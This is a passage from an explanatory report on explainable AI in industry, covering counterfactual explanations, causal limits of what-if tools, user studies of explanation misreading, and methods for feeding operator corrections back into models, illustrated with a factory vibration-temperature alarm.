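In the factory alarm example, both readings are high (v = 1 and t = 1), the risk is 0.75, and the alarm stays silent at 0.50 or below. The distance is the total change in v and t. With λ = 1, the penalty for leaving the readings alone is only 0.25², or about 0.06. Any useful change has a larger penalty, so the search changes nothing. With λ = 100, the penalty for leaving them alone is 6.25, and the search lowers vibration until the risk is about 0.51. As λ rises further, the result approaches a vibration of 0.44 and a risk of 0.50.

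But vibration in this model is either 0 or 1, so 0.44 is meaningless. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and keeping the closer result. In the alarm model, allowing only 0 and 1 leaves two single changes that work: normal vibration or normal temperature.

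The law school search also suggested impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in the average counted as small. The researchers' preferred distance corrects for this by dividing each change by the feature's usual variation:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their median. This distance measure also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. With it, the search did not change the grade averages but changed the exam scores and, for black students, race, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on race.

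The choice of distance also affects what an operator sees. Suppose the sensors report actual measurements, and either lowering the temperature by 15 degrees or lowering the vibration by 2 mm/s would silence the alarm. If the median absolute deviations are 5 degrees and 0.5 mm/s, the two changes have distances of 3 and 4, so the screen shows the temperature change. A mechanic might find the vibration much easier to fix, but the formula doesn't account for cost, time or whether anyone can make the change.

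Designers therefore add constraints to keep the suggestions feasible:

- They can limit each value to the range in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did for a model of diabetes risk.
- They can let users lock features that nobody can change. *ViCE* (2020) gives the example of a patient's age.
- For a signal over time, they can restrict the change to one continuous stretch. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes this among several ways of keeping edited signals realistic.

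Even a carefully designed search for counterfactuals can return readings that no plant would produce. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) uses counterfactuals to show what would change one diagnosis into another, such as a sensor fault into a leak. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee plausible results.

### Cooling the machine

The alarm model predicts a risk of 0.40 at normal temperature. This correctly describes the model's output, but an operator deciding whether to cool the machine needs to know how the plant works, specifically whether heat damages the bearing or a damaged bearing produces heat.

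Suppose the factory installs fans on 100 machines with both readings high, which brings their temperature back to normal. The model now predicts 40 breakdowns instead of 75. If heat was wearing out the bearings, and the hot and cool machines in the data were otherwise alike, about 40 machines will break down. If worn bearings were causing both the shaking and the heat, the fans don't help the bearings, and about 75 machines will still break down, without an alarm.

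The figure of 0.40 comes from machines in the training data that shook but stayed cool. Perhaps many of them had a loose mounting instead of a worn bearing. Statisticians distinguish between finding a machine in that condition and putting it there:

- P(breakdown | v = 1, t = 0) is the share of breakdowns among machines that were shaking and cool when someone read the sensors.
- P(breakdown | v = 1, do(t = 0)) is the share of breakdowns among shaking machines that someone has cooled.

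An ordinary predictive model estimates only the share among machines found in that condition. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out of their method, arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that people checking their own records for errors don't need one. They accepted that experts might need one, such as medical staff deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a risk group. An operator deciding whether to adjust a cooling valve is in much the same position.

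Checking for errors is useful in a factory too. If the temperature sensor may have jammed, the operator can set the temperature to normal on the screen and see that the alarm depends on that reading. That is a good reason to measure the machine with a handheld thermometer before stopping production. If the machine is cool, 0.40 is the prediction the model would have made with a working sensor. What-if exploration gives the right answer here because the operator is correcting the model's information, not changing the machine.

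To answer the question about cooling, a model would have to represent how a change in one part of the plant affects the others. For the alarm, it would need to include bearing wear, which is not an input to the present formula, and specify whether wear causes heat, heat causes wear, or both. The training data may not show which is true, so engineers would have to determine this from their knowledge of the machine or from experiments.

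*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) takes the experimental approach. Two different faults in a robot's perception can cause the same reliability test to fail, so the researchers model each possible fault separately. They create each fault under controlled conditions to estimate how the test responds to it. A factory could similarly take a machine with a worn bearing and run it with and without the fan.

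However, real machines never repeat a run exactly, so a counterfactual built from recorded runs is only approximate. *FactoryBench* (2026) recorded a normal run and several runs with a fault introduced at the same moment, then kept the faulty run whose readings before the fault best matched the normal one. A simulator can start both runs from identical conditions, but the accuracy of its answer depends on how closely it matches the plant.

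*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) shows how a causal model, once built, can trace a problem to its source. In a case study of an attack on a water-treatment system, the model identified the manipulated sensor as the main cause and traced the disturbance from it through two connected components. An attribution could have highlighted all three without showing where the problem began. Counterfactual analysis took 2.3 seconds, so computing time would not be a serious obstacle for a decision like the one about the fan, but getting the causal links right is much harder.

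### Reading a counterfactual as advice

People tend to treat counterfactuals about a model as advice about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), 93 people advised an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including his education and whether he owned an office plant. One group was told nothing about AI, and another learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

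Participants rated how well each factor predicted salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it. Those who saw counterfactuals gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors than did people who saw only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals seem to have changed participants' beliefs about what would work.

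A second experiment with 271 people replicated the effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors might not cause higher salaries. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered recommendations to about the level of those who saw only a prediction. The original effect was fairly small, and the participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of salaries. Experienced operators might be harder to mislead about their own plant, although many of the mine and pulp-mill operators who tried a forecasting dashboard assumed that important features were causes. A similar note would be easy to add to a factory screen.

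### What child-welfare screeners wanted

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) encountered the same difficulty in child welfare. They worked with 19 screeners who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse in a Colorado county. A model with 461 features gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal from home within two years. In interviews, screeners wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model had learned correlations, so they couldn't learn this from it. For example, if more past reports raise a child's score, an office could lower future scores by recording fewer reports without making the child any safer.

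The researchers nevertheless built a what-if page, which they called a sandbox. Users could change up to four factors at a time, and a table showed how the score would change if each yes-or-no factor were reversed. Screeners worried that colleagues might read the page as a list of recommended actions. They thought it would be more useful as a supervision tool for reviewing predictions and decisions afterwards.

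Thirteen screeners then used the tool in 73 analyses of realistic cases. They marked the sandbox as helpful in 16.4% of these analyses, compared with 91.8% for a list showing how much each factor raised or lowered the score. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had too little time, that the sandbox helped only people with a specific question in mind, and that its table partly repeated the list. The study did not measure whether the sandbox or the list improved screeners' decisions.

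The sandbox also let users create impossible combinations of factors. The model had one factor for a child's age in years and separate factors for age groups. A user could change the age to ten while another factor still described the child as under one year old. One participant wasn't sure whether changing one factor would change the others. The team solved this by combining the linked factors into one.

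What-if exploration can mislead when a user changes one reading but not the others tied to it. This would often happen in factories, because their readings are physically connected. Suppose an operator sets a machine's speed to zero on the screen but leaves the vibration high. A stopped machine can't shake like that, so the training data contain no such case, but the model will still calculate a risk and the screen will display it like any other. Software can prevent some of these errors by changing linked readings together. It could also warn the operator when no past case resembles the edited one.

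Models can be much less accurate outside their training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, using only data on people in their mid-twenties or older. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for younger defendants. Those defendants were real people, so their combinations of features were possible. Predictions could be even less reliable when a user edits an input into something impossible.

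### Past cases as counterfactuals

Showing a real past case avoids impossible combinations of values. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) chose this approach after interviews with and observations of ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When the process drifted, operators plotted related readings from as far back as eight hours. If that didn't reveal the cause, they looked for a similar situation weeks, months or a year earlier to see what had worked.

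The team's prototype automated part of this search. The screen showed a forecast of the Kappa number, the measure of lignin left in the pulp, with a green zone from 27 to 32 around the ideal value of 30. When the forecast was outside the zone, the system found the five most similar past samples with values inside it. Operators could compare the readings from those samples with the current ones and see how important each sensor was to the model.

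Five operators tried the prototype in February 2024. Four thought the past samples and feature importance together best helped them understand why the model made its predictions. When asked which explanation helped them find an adjustment, three chose the past samples and one chose both. Nearly all used the comparison panel extensively.

These preferences come from five people at one plant who saw both explanations on the same screen. The prototype also had wrong names for some sensors, and the researchers had to ask participants to treat it as a mock-up. Nobody tested whether the adjustments would have corrected the Kappa number.

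Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the past samples were not counterfactuals in Wachter and colleagues' sense, because the system didn't look for the smallest set of changes. A past sample may differ from the present in dozens of ways. If Kappa was normal last March when the cooking temperature was lower and the wood was different, the operator can't tell which difference mattered. Some operators were dissatisfied when the past readings didn't closely match the current ones. They also wanted to know when each sample was recorded, whether its values came from sensors or the laboratory, and what outside influences had affected the process. This information would help them judge whether an old remedy was likely to work again.

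*Potential for Counterfactual Explanations to Support Digitalized Plant Operations* (Bhakte and Srinivasan, 2024) also used past samples, to explain a neural network's predictions about a simulated chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. The network classified the reactor as being in one of two normal states or as having one of five faults. For each prediction, the method found similar past samples from the predicted class and the next most likely classes, then plotted them for a few key variables.

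In one run, the coolant became too cold, which cooled the reactor, slowed the reaction and left more of the raw material unreacted. At one point early in the fault, the network assigned probabilities of 0.42 to a loss of catalyst activity, 0.34 to the coolant fault and 0.24 to normal operation. From the nearest normal samples, the researchers concluded that the coolant had to rise to 345.20 degrees and the reactor to 402.10. They present this as guidance an operator can act on.

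An operator can't use those two figures as separate settings, because the colder coolant had cooled the reactor. The operator would also still need to deal with whatever was chilling the coolant. Bhakte and Srinivasan argue that sampling from past data automatically includes the causal relationships between variables. Past samples preserve values that occurred together, but they don't show which value caused the other. A simulator would have been a good place to try the suggested changes, but the paper reports no such trial and no test with operators.

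The same samples were more convincing for telling faults apart. In past coolant faults near the current readings, concentration changed by 0.0015 mol/L for each one-degree change in temperature. In past catalyst faults, only one variable changed. An operator who compared the new readings with these patterns might have recognised the coolant fault before the network, which needed 11 samples. This use doesn't require assuming what would happen if someone changed a setting.

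### Reading more into an explanation than it supports

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. The researchers interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the prediction for one applicant changes as one feature varies. An ICE curve is in effect a what-if exploration computed in advance.

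Participants usually understood what an explanation showed directly. When they needed something it didn't show, they seldom noticed the gap and relied on their own assumptions to work out an answer. Seven of the nine wrongly thought that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important for the original prediction. In the alarm example, under one choice of distance, the counterfactual changes the temperature, even though vibration has the larger share of the original attribution (0.375 against 0.275).

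All nine also assumed that trends in one applicant's ICE curves applied to other applicants. In the alarm model, a rise from normal to high temperature adds 0.35 to the risk on a shaking machine but only 0.20 on a steady one. A team leader who learned the effect of heat from one machine's curve would misjudge it on the other.

Giving people all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that only supplied the right explanation for each question. Some participants used the new explanation to confirm what they already believed. The researchers therefore designed a chatbot that tells users why the current explanation doesn't answer their question, then shows one that does. If someone looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot says that the curves don't measure this and provides a feature attribution.

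They tested the remedy online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short description. A second group could also use a chatbot that explained the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version of the chatbot, which also supplied another explanation. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

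| Share of these six questions answered correctly | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot explains the limits and supplies another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the other four questions did not fall, so participants hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Both chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, while the group without one spent 10, so some of the chatbot groups' improvement may have come from the extra practice. But practice time can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, so that comparison is the strongest evidence for supplying another explanation. Even with the full version, people got more than a third of the "cannot tell" questions wrong. The experiment did not test counterfactuals, so it is uncertain how well the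 remedy would work for them.

The remedy also requires an explanation that can answer the question. No explanation of the alarm model can show an operator whether cooling will save the bearing. A chatbot on the factory floor would have to say so and direct the operator to a mechanic, or to a causal model if the factory had one.

### Interactive and static explanations compared

People who misread a fixed explanation might correct themselves by exploring the model. Liu and colleagues ran randomised experiments to test whether such exploration improves decisions. Online workers made predictions about defendants from two data sets, or identified people's professions from short biographies. Some of those who received AI help saw a fixed display that highlighted important features, while others could also change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and watch the prediction change.

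The interactive version did not make people more accurate, but those who used it for the defendants were more likely to say that the AI's help was useful. An exploratory analysis suggested a possible harm. Participants with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Choosing what to change may have led them to test the features they already suspected were important.

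The participants were online workers judging unfamiliar cases, using simple models whose feature weights were already on the screen. Operators who know what can vary in their plant might ask better questions. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding of a model. The two results are compatible, since someone can learn how a model responds to age without getting better at predicting what a defendant will do.

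Studies of image recognition also give mixed results. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), users decided whether to accept a model's label for a bird. Some could select parts of the photograph for the model to compare and see how its answer changed, but this did not always improve accuracy. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared three kinds of interaction with 24 participants. Interaction gave them more control and helped them understand the original static explanation, though some controls were overwhelming. The paper recommends a good default view and limits on what users can change. For an alarm, the screen might open with the two changes that would silence it and offer controls only for readings that can vary separately.

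Frequent use of a what-if tool does not show that it is working. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports that usage logs from a tool for checking model fairness did not correlate with users' understanding. Curious users and confused users both hovered over the explanations, and one participant didn't know what the what-if display was comparing until they hovered. If a factory logs hundreds of clicks on its what-if controls, the operators may be learning about the model or still working out what the controls do.

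## How can a user's feedback reach and improve the model?

An operator who explores a prediction may become convinced that the model is wrong, but the model won't improve unless the operator can report this to someone who can change it. The EXPLAIN Project, which tried several ways of collecting feedback in industry, concluded that operators need an adequate explanation before they can give useful feedback. An operator who sees only a risk of 0.75 can report that the mechanic found no fault, but needs to see which sensors the model relied on to report that it used the wrong one.

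Users can report at least four kinds of problem, which call for different responses.

| Report | Example from the factory alarm | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The alarm sounded, but the bearing was fine | Add the true outcome to the training data |
| Right prediction, wrong reason | The bearing was worn, but the screen attributed most of the risk to the time of day | Train the model to ignore the time of day |
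| Nuisance alarm | The machine always shakes for ten minutes after a tool change | Filter out these alarms |
| Missing circumstance | A technician had just fitted a new temperature sensor | Correct the readings, or record sensor changes as a new feature |

A single false alarm doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If a predicted risk of 0.75 is accurate, about 10 of every 40 alarms at that level will be false. Twenty false alarms out of 40 would be strong evidence that the model overestimates the risk, so someone has to collect the reports and count them.

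Nuisance alarms may need no retraining, since the readings really are unusual. One method in the EXPLAIN guidebook filters out anomalies similar to those users have already tagged, much like an email spam filter. But a bearing that fails just after a tool change may produce the same readings, so the factory should limit the filter to those ten minutes and to the usual amount of shaking.

### From the operator's screen to a notice

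Suppose the factory gives the alarm model a third feature, which records whether it is the night shift. When the factory collected the training data, it ran its old machines only at night and its new ones only by day. The old machines broke down more often, so the model learned to predict a higher risk at night. The factory has since started running both old and new machines on both shifts.

One night the alarm sounds and the mechanic finds a worn bearing. The alarm was right, but the explanation on the screen attributes most of the risk to the night shift. The operator selects "right alarm, wrong reason", marks the night shift as irrelevant and adds the note "The old machines used to run at night." The system saves this feedback with the readings, the prediction, the explanation and the model version.

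A data scientist and a process engineer review the report. They find that the night shift contributes heavily to many other alarms, and the old production schedule confirms the operator's note. They retrain the model, test it on recent readings from both shifts and put it into use. The operator then receives a notice that the model now uses the machine's age instead of the shift.

The notice matters partly because retraining a complex model can take hours or days, according to the EXPLAIN Project, and the review takes time too. Until the model is updated, the operator will keep seeing the same bad explanation and may reasonably conclude that nobody read the report. The guidebook recommends showing users how their feedback improved the system, to encourage them to keep giving it. *Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt et al., 2024) repeats similar advice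 from earlier work that systems should make the benefit clear to users, always honour their feedback, show them gradual changes, and let them undo a correction, because feedback can also make a system worse.

Honouring a report can't mean accepting every correction. If the reviewers reject one, they can still tell the operator why.

### Correcting the model with altered copies

Correcting a label is simple, but telling a model that its reason was wrong takes more work. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method called CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME for its explanations. It repeats five steps:

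1. The program chooses an unlabelled case, usually one on which the model is uncertain.
2. The model predicts a label, and LIME shows which parts of the input mattered most.
3. The user checks both. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts.
4. For each marked part, the program makes one or more copies of the case in which that part is different but the label is the same.
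5. The program adds the case and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

The copies work by removing the link between the shift and breakdowns. Suppose the training data contain 100 night readings and 100 day readings from shaking machines, and 80 of the night readings and 20 of the day readings came before a breakdown. The model learns a risk of 80% at night and 20% by day. The program then copies every reading, switching the shift in the copy but keeping the outcome. Each shift now has 200 readings, 100 of which came before a breakdown, so the risk is 50% on both and the shift no longer helps the model predict breakdowns.

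But 50% is a poor prediction for both old and new machines. The shift was a stand-in for age, and removing it leaves the model with no information about how old a machine is. The data scientist needs the operator's note to add that information, which would let the model learn the 80% risk for old machines and the 20% risk for new ones. A form that only let operators mark irrelevant features would have left out this note, the most useful part of the operator's report.

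The copies also describe machines that never existed. If the factory turned off its cooling at night and this damaged the bearings, the shift would matter, and the copies would be false evidence that it didn't.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They added a grey patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without the copies had 48% accuracy on the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%.

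The researchers also tested a case where labels alone could not correct the model. Each small coloured image satisfied either both of two rules or neither, so a model could learn either rule and get every label right. Corrections moved one type of classifier towards whichever rule they chose, but had little effect on another type that tended to spread its weight across many features. Whether feedback works therefore depends partly on the model.

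In these tests a program made the corrections, and they were always complete and correct. In the clothing test it also corrected every training picture. A single report from an operator would add only a few copies to thousands of records and change almost nothing, so reviewers would have to apply the correction to all the affected records, as in the night-shift calculation. They also need to keep the original training data, as *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) points out.

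### Penalising the wrong reason

Another approach leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the loss, like the one for the source tag on the horse photographs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied such a penalty to whatever features people marked as irrelevant. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the model's weights small, their loss is

loss = prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × g_nd)²

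Here A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient g_nd measures how quickly the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. For the output, Ross and colleagues used the sum of the log predicted probabilities over all classes. The penalty is zero for unmarked features, and λ controls its strength. Each mark applies to one case, so a user can mark a feature as irrelevant in one case and leave it unmarked in another where it matters.

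Suppose a simple model of the shaking machines predicts a + w × night, where night is 1 on the night shift and 0 by day. The gradient for the shift is w. Without a penalty, training sets w to 0.60, the gap between 80% and 20%. If the prediction error is the sum of the squared errors over all cases and the shift is marked in every case, the best value becomes

w = 0.15 / (0.25 + λ)

With λ = 1, w falls to 0.12, and the predictions are 56% at night and 44% by day. The model still uses the shift, but much less. Ross and colleagues preferred this gradual penalty to deleting the feature because people's marks can be imprecise.

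Data scientists usually choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on data held back from training, but this fails if old machines ran only at night in those data too. A model that uses the shift will then score best, so they would choose no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with misleading grey patches like those in the clothing pictures. Accuracy on the test images was 96% without patches but fell to 55% when the patches misled the model. Penalising the model for relying on the patches restored the original accuracy. In a test with the two-rule images, about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, were enough to switch the model from one rule to the other. When every small batch of training data included marked examples, 50 were enough.

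For cases where nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues also trained a series of models, penalising each new one for relying on the features that had mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can then choose the model that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits, the second model already recovered the original accuracy. An operator might find it easier to choose between two explanations of the same alarm than to find the fault in one.

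Users may also want to say that a feature should count for more. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes EluciDebug, a system that lets them change feature weights. *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) proposes a method for correcting any attribution, not just those of irrelevant features. This would suit a mechanic who thinks the alarm gives vibration too little weight.

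### Marking time and frequency in sensor data

A plant's sensors produce long curves, and a misleading pattern may affect only part of a curve. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024), which received funding from EXPLAIN, adapts the penalty to such data in a method called RioT. The user sees which moments in a recording influenced the prediction and marks those that shouldn't have. Training then penalises attribution to the marked moments.

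Some patterns can't be marked this way because they run through the whole recording. For example, a nearby motor might add a constant hum to a vibration signal. If the factory recorded most of its faulty machines near that motor, a model could learn to recognise the hum instead of the fault. RioT therefore also breaks the attribution down into frequencies with a Fourier transform, which describes a curve as a sum of regular waves. The user can mark the frequency of the hum without telling the model to ignore any moment in the recording. The full loss is

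loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (penalty for marked times) + λ₂ × (penalty for marked frequencies)

The most relevant test involved detecting defective production runs from the sensor data of a high-speed metal press. The press's speed changes the sensor curve but not the quality of the parts. In the training data, normal and defective runs never had the same speed, so a model could learn to recognise speeds instead of defects. An expert marked the regions of the curve that vary with speed.

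| Training of the press model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Misleading data, no feedback | 66% |
| Misleading data, part of the affected area marked | 78% |
| Misleading data, whole affected area marked | 82% |
| Normal and defective runs at the same speed | 95% |

After the first round of marking, the explanations showed that the model was relying on other regions affected by speed, so the researchers extended the marked area. The difference between 78% and 82% is small compared with the variation between training runs, but both are clearly better than 66%. The best result came from better data, so recording normal and defective runs at the same speed, if the factory can do it, will probably help more than marking the curves.

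The same problem appeared in sleep recordings to which the researchers had added two misleading patterns, one in time and one in frequency. Accuracy was 10% without feedback, 24% with only the time pattern marked and 4% with only the frequency pattern marked. Marking both raised it to 48%, compared with 62% for a model trained without the patterns. Correcting one bad reason may lead the model to rely on another, so someone has to check the new explanations after each retraining.

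Kraus and colleagues found that marking just 5% of the training examples helped a great deal, and that accuracy fell only slightly when up to 10% of the feedback was wrong. The wrong marks were random, however, so the second result may not hold in practice. Operators who work together may share a mistaken belief and all mark the same useful sensor. The method has also been tried only on recordings of one variable at a time, whereas a control room may have hundreds.

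### Learning from corrections people already make

*Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at the European Central Bank that learns from work people already do, whereas CAIPI and RioT require extra work from users. The bank keeps a database of about 7 million current securities, such as bonds and shares. Fixed rules flag suspicious entries, and data quality managers at national central banks confirm or correct them. The database logs every change, which gave the researchers more than a million past corrections.

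They trained a model on this log to predict which entries a manager would correct. The system then ranks entries by

priority = probability of a correction × value of the security

An entry with a 20% chance of being wrong on a €5 billion bond therefore ranks far above one with a 90% chance on a €10 million bond. A factory could rank alarms the same way, by multiplying the risk of a breakdown by its cost.

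People who use the published data may find an error that the model missed. They tell a data quality manager, who passes the report to a team of business experts and data scientists. The team confirms that the model missed the error, then looks for the reason in similar training cases, the features that influenced the prediction, and simple rules that approximate the model. These explanations help the team investigate, but a person can report the error without one. EXPLAIN's conclusion that feedback requires explanation therefore applies more to reports about a model's reasons than to reports of plain errors.

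The model's performance depended heavily on the source of the feedback. Managers had made most of the logged corrections with a bulk-editing tool. They used a second tool to review flagged entries one by one, and the model was supposed to help with that review. In the full test data, 96% of the issue dates the model flagged were ones that managers had changed, and it caught 67% of all such changes. It caught none of the corrections made with the second tool. It also failed completely on coupon dates and maturity dates. Managers had used the two tools to correct different kinds of error, so a million examples from one were of limited use for the other.

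A model trained on corrections learns what experts usually correct, and they may miss some errors. An error that no manager noticed looks like a correct entry in the log. Mougan and colleagues tested the model only on past records, before full deployment, so they don't report whether it saved time or improved the database.

### Does giving feedback change trust?

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that being able to correct a system made people trust it less. They asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed that the system would learn from this. The others only said whether each result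 was right. Depending on the group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when it improved. The researchers suggest that correcting an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable. Among people who gave corrections, though, those who saw accuracy rise were more confident that the system had used their feedback properly than those who saw it stay the same.

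The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested these differences separately in an experiment with 107 people, reusing some of the earlier data. Believing that the system was learning made no measurable difference. People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time, but they did not trust it significantly less, and the difference in their accuracy estimates was of borderline significance. The researchers' summary that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy fits their 2020 results better than the 2026 ones.

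Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a system that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. It showed the five words that mattered most to each prediction. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the predictions, and some both corrected the predictions and chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups thought the system improved, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

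Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because a face is either in the box or not, while the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion. People who choose words may feel they are teaching the system how they think rather than correcting its mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the material, the explanations and the effort required, and drawing boxes may have been more tedious. The people who corrected only the textbook predictions were also fixing plain errors, yet their trust was no lower than that of people who gave no feedback.

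Explanations can change trust even when the user corrects nothing. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated system learning to classify tiny images from someone else's corrections. Its predictions were the same in every session. Without explanations, 6 students believed it had learned the correct rule. That number rose to 11 when the explanations came to match the rule, and fell to 2 when they never matched it. An operator who reports the night shift as a wrong reason for an alarm, and then sees it disappear from the explanation, has better reason to trust the alarm than one who reads only that the model has been updated.

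None of these participants worked with a system for long or depended on it. Operators would give feedback for years, and only when they chose to, while Honeycutt's participants had to judge every item. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct it. In other studies they cite, of human teams, people had less trust in a leader who had ignored their input. A factory may therefore do worse if it collects reports and never answers them than if it doesn't ask for them.

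### Who should be able to correct the model?

The EXPLAIN guidebook recommends letting all relevant users give feedback, because people in different jobs notice different problems. It also recommends sometimes limiting feedback to qualified users, mainly because operators with different experience may label similar situations differently. One operator may call an alarm false because the machine kept running, while another calls it correct because the bearing was slightly worn. Training on both labels gives the model contradictory examples for the same readings. The guidebook doesn't report how often this happened.

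Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of three operators labels an alarm correctly 90% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if all three learned the same bad habit from the same shift leader, the majority will be no better than any one of them. The guidebook suggests giving more weight to experienced users, but their experience can be out of date, for example if they learned the job on machines the factory has since replaced.

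Restricting who can report problems would lose information that only some people have. A field operator may hear that an engine sounds wrong before any sensor detects it, and a new operator's confused report may reveal that the explanation is unclear even if the model is right. But ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* describes a design in which end users can trigger further training themselves. If nobody reviews their feedback first, one mistaken operator could make the alarm worse for everyone.

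It is probably better to let anyone report a problem but let only qualified reviewers decide what goes into the training data. The feedback form should also include a "not sure" option, because someone forced to confirm or reject an alarm may guess. The Boxberg operators were uneasy about confirm and reject buttons.

Review takes time, so how thoroughly a factory can review each report depends on how many it receives. Two people can easily discuss each of 40 alarms in a quarter. An inspection line that photographs thousands of circuit boards a day would need a program to group similar reports, and experts to check a sample from each group and every case on which operators disagree.

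## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

Feedback improves a model over weeks or months, but during a shift the operator has to decide with the model as it is. An explanation might help in four ways, which studies often mix up:

- Liking: the operator finds the explanation clear or useful, or reports more trust in the system.
- Understanding: the operator knows how the model behaves, for example that the factory alarm sounds only when vibration and temperature are both high.
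- Appropriate reliance: the operator follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.
- Better decisions: the plant has fewer needless stoppages and fewer broken machines.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next. An operator can understand the alarm model and still not know whether a particular bearing is worn. An operator who rightly rejects a diagnosis of a worn bearing may still not discover that the real fault is a loose mounting. The preferences that operators expressed at Boxberg and in the pulp mills are mostly evidence of what they like.

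### How more trust can lower accuracy

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 machines has a fault, and is correct for 75 of them. The operator can follow or override each prediction. There are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong prediction gives the right one.

| | Right predictions followed | Right predictions overridden | Wrong predictions followed | Wrong predictions overridden | Correct decisions |
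|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 66 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 76 |

With explanations, the operator follows 81 predictions instead of 65, which looks like a success if the aim was to increase trust. But ten of the 16 extra predictions are wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 76. The model would have got 75 right by itself. In general,

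team accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the model's accuracy, F is the share of right predictions the operator follows, and R is the share of wrong predictions the operator overrides. Here F rises from 80% to 88%, but R falls from 80% to 40%.

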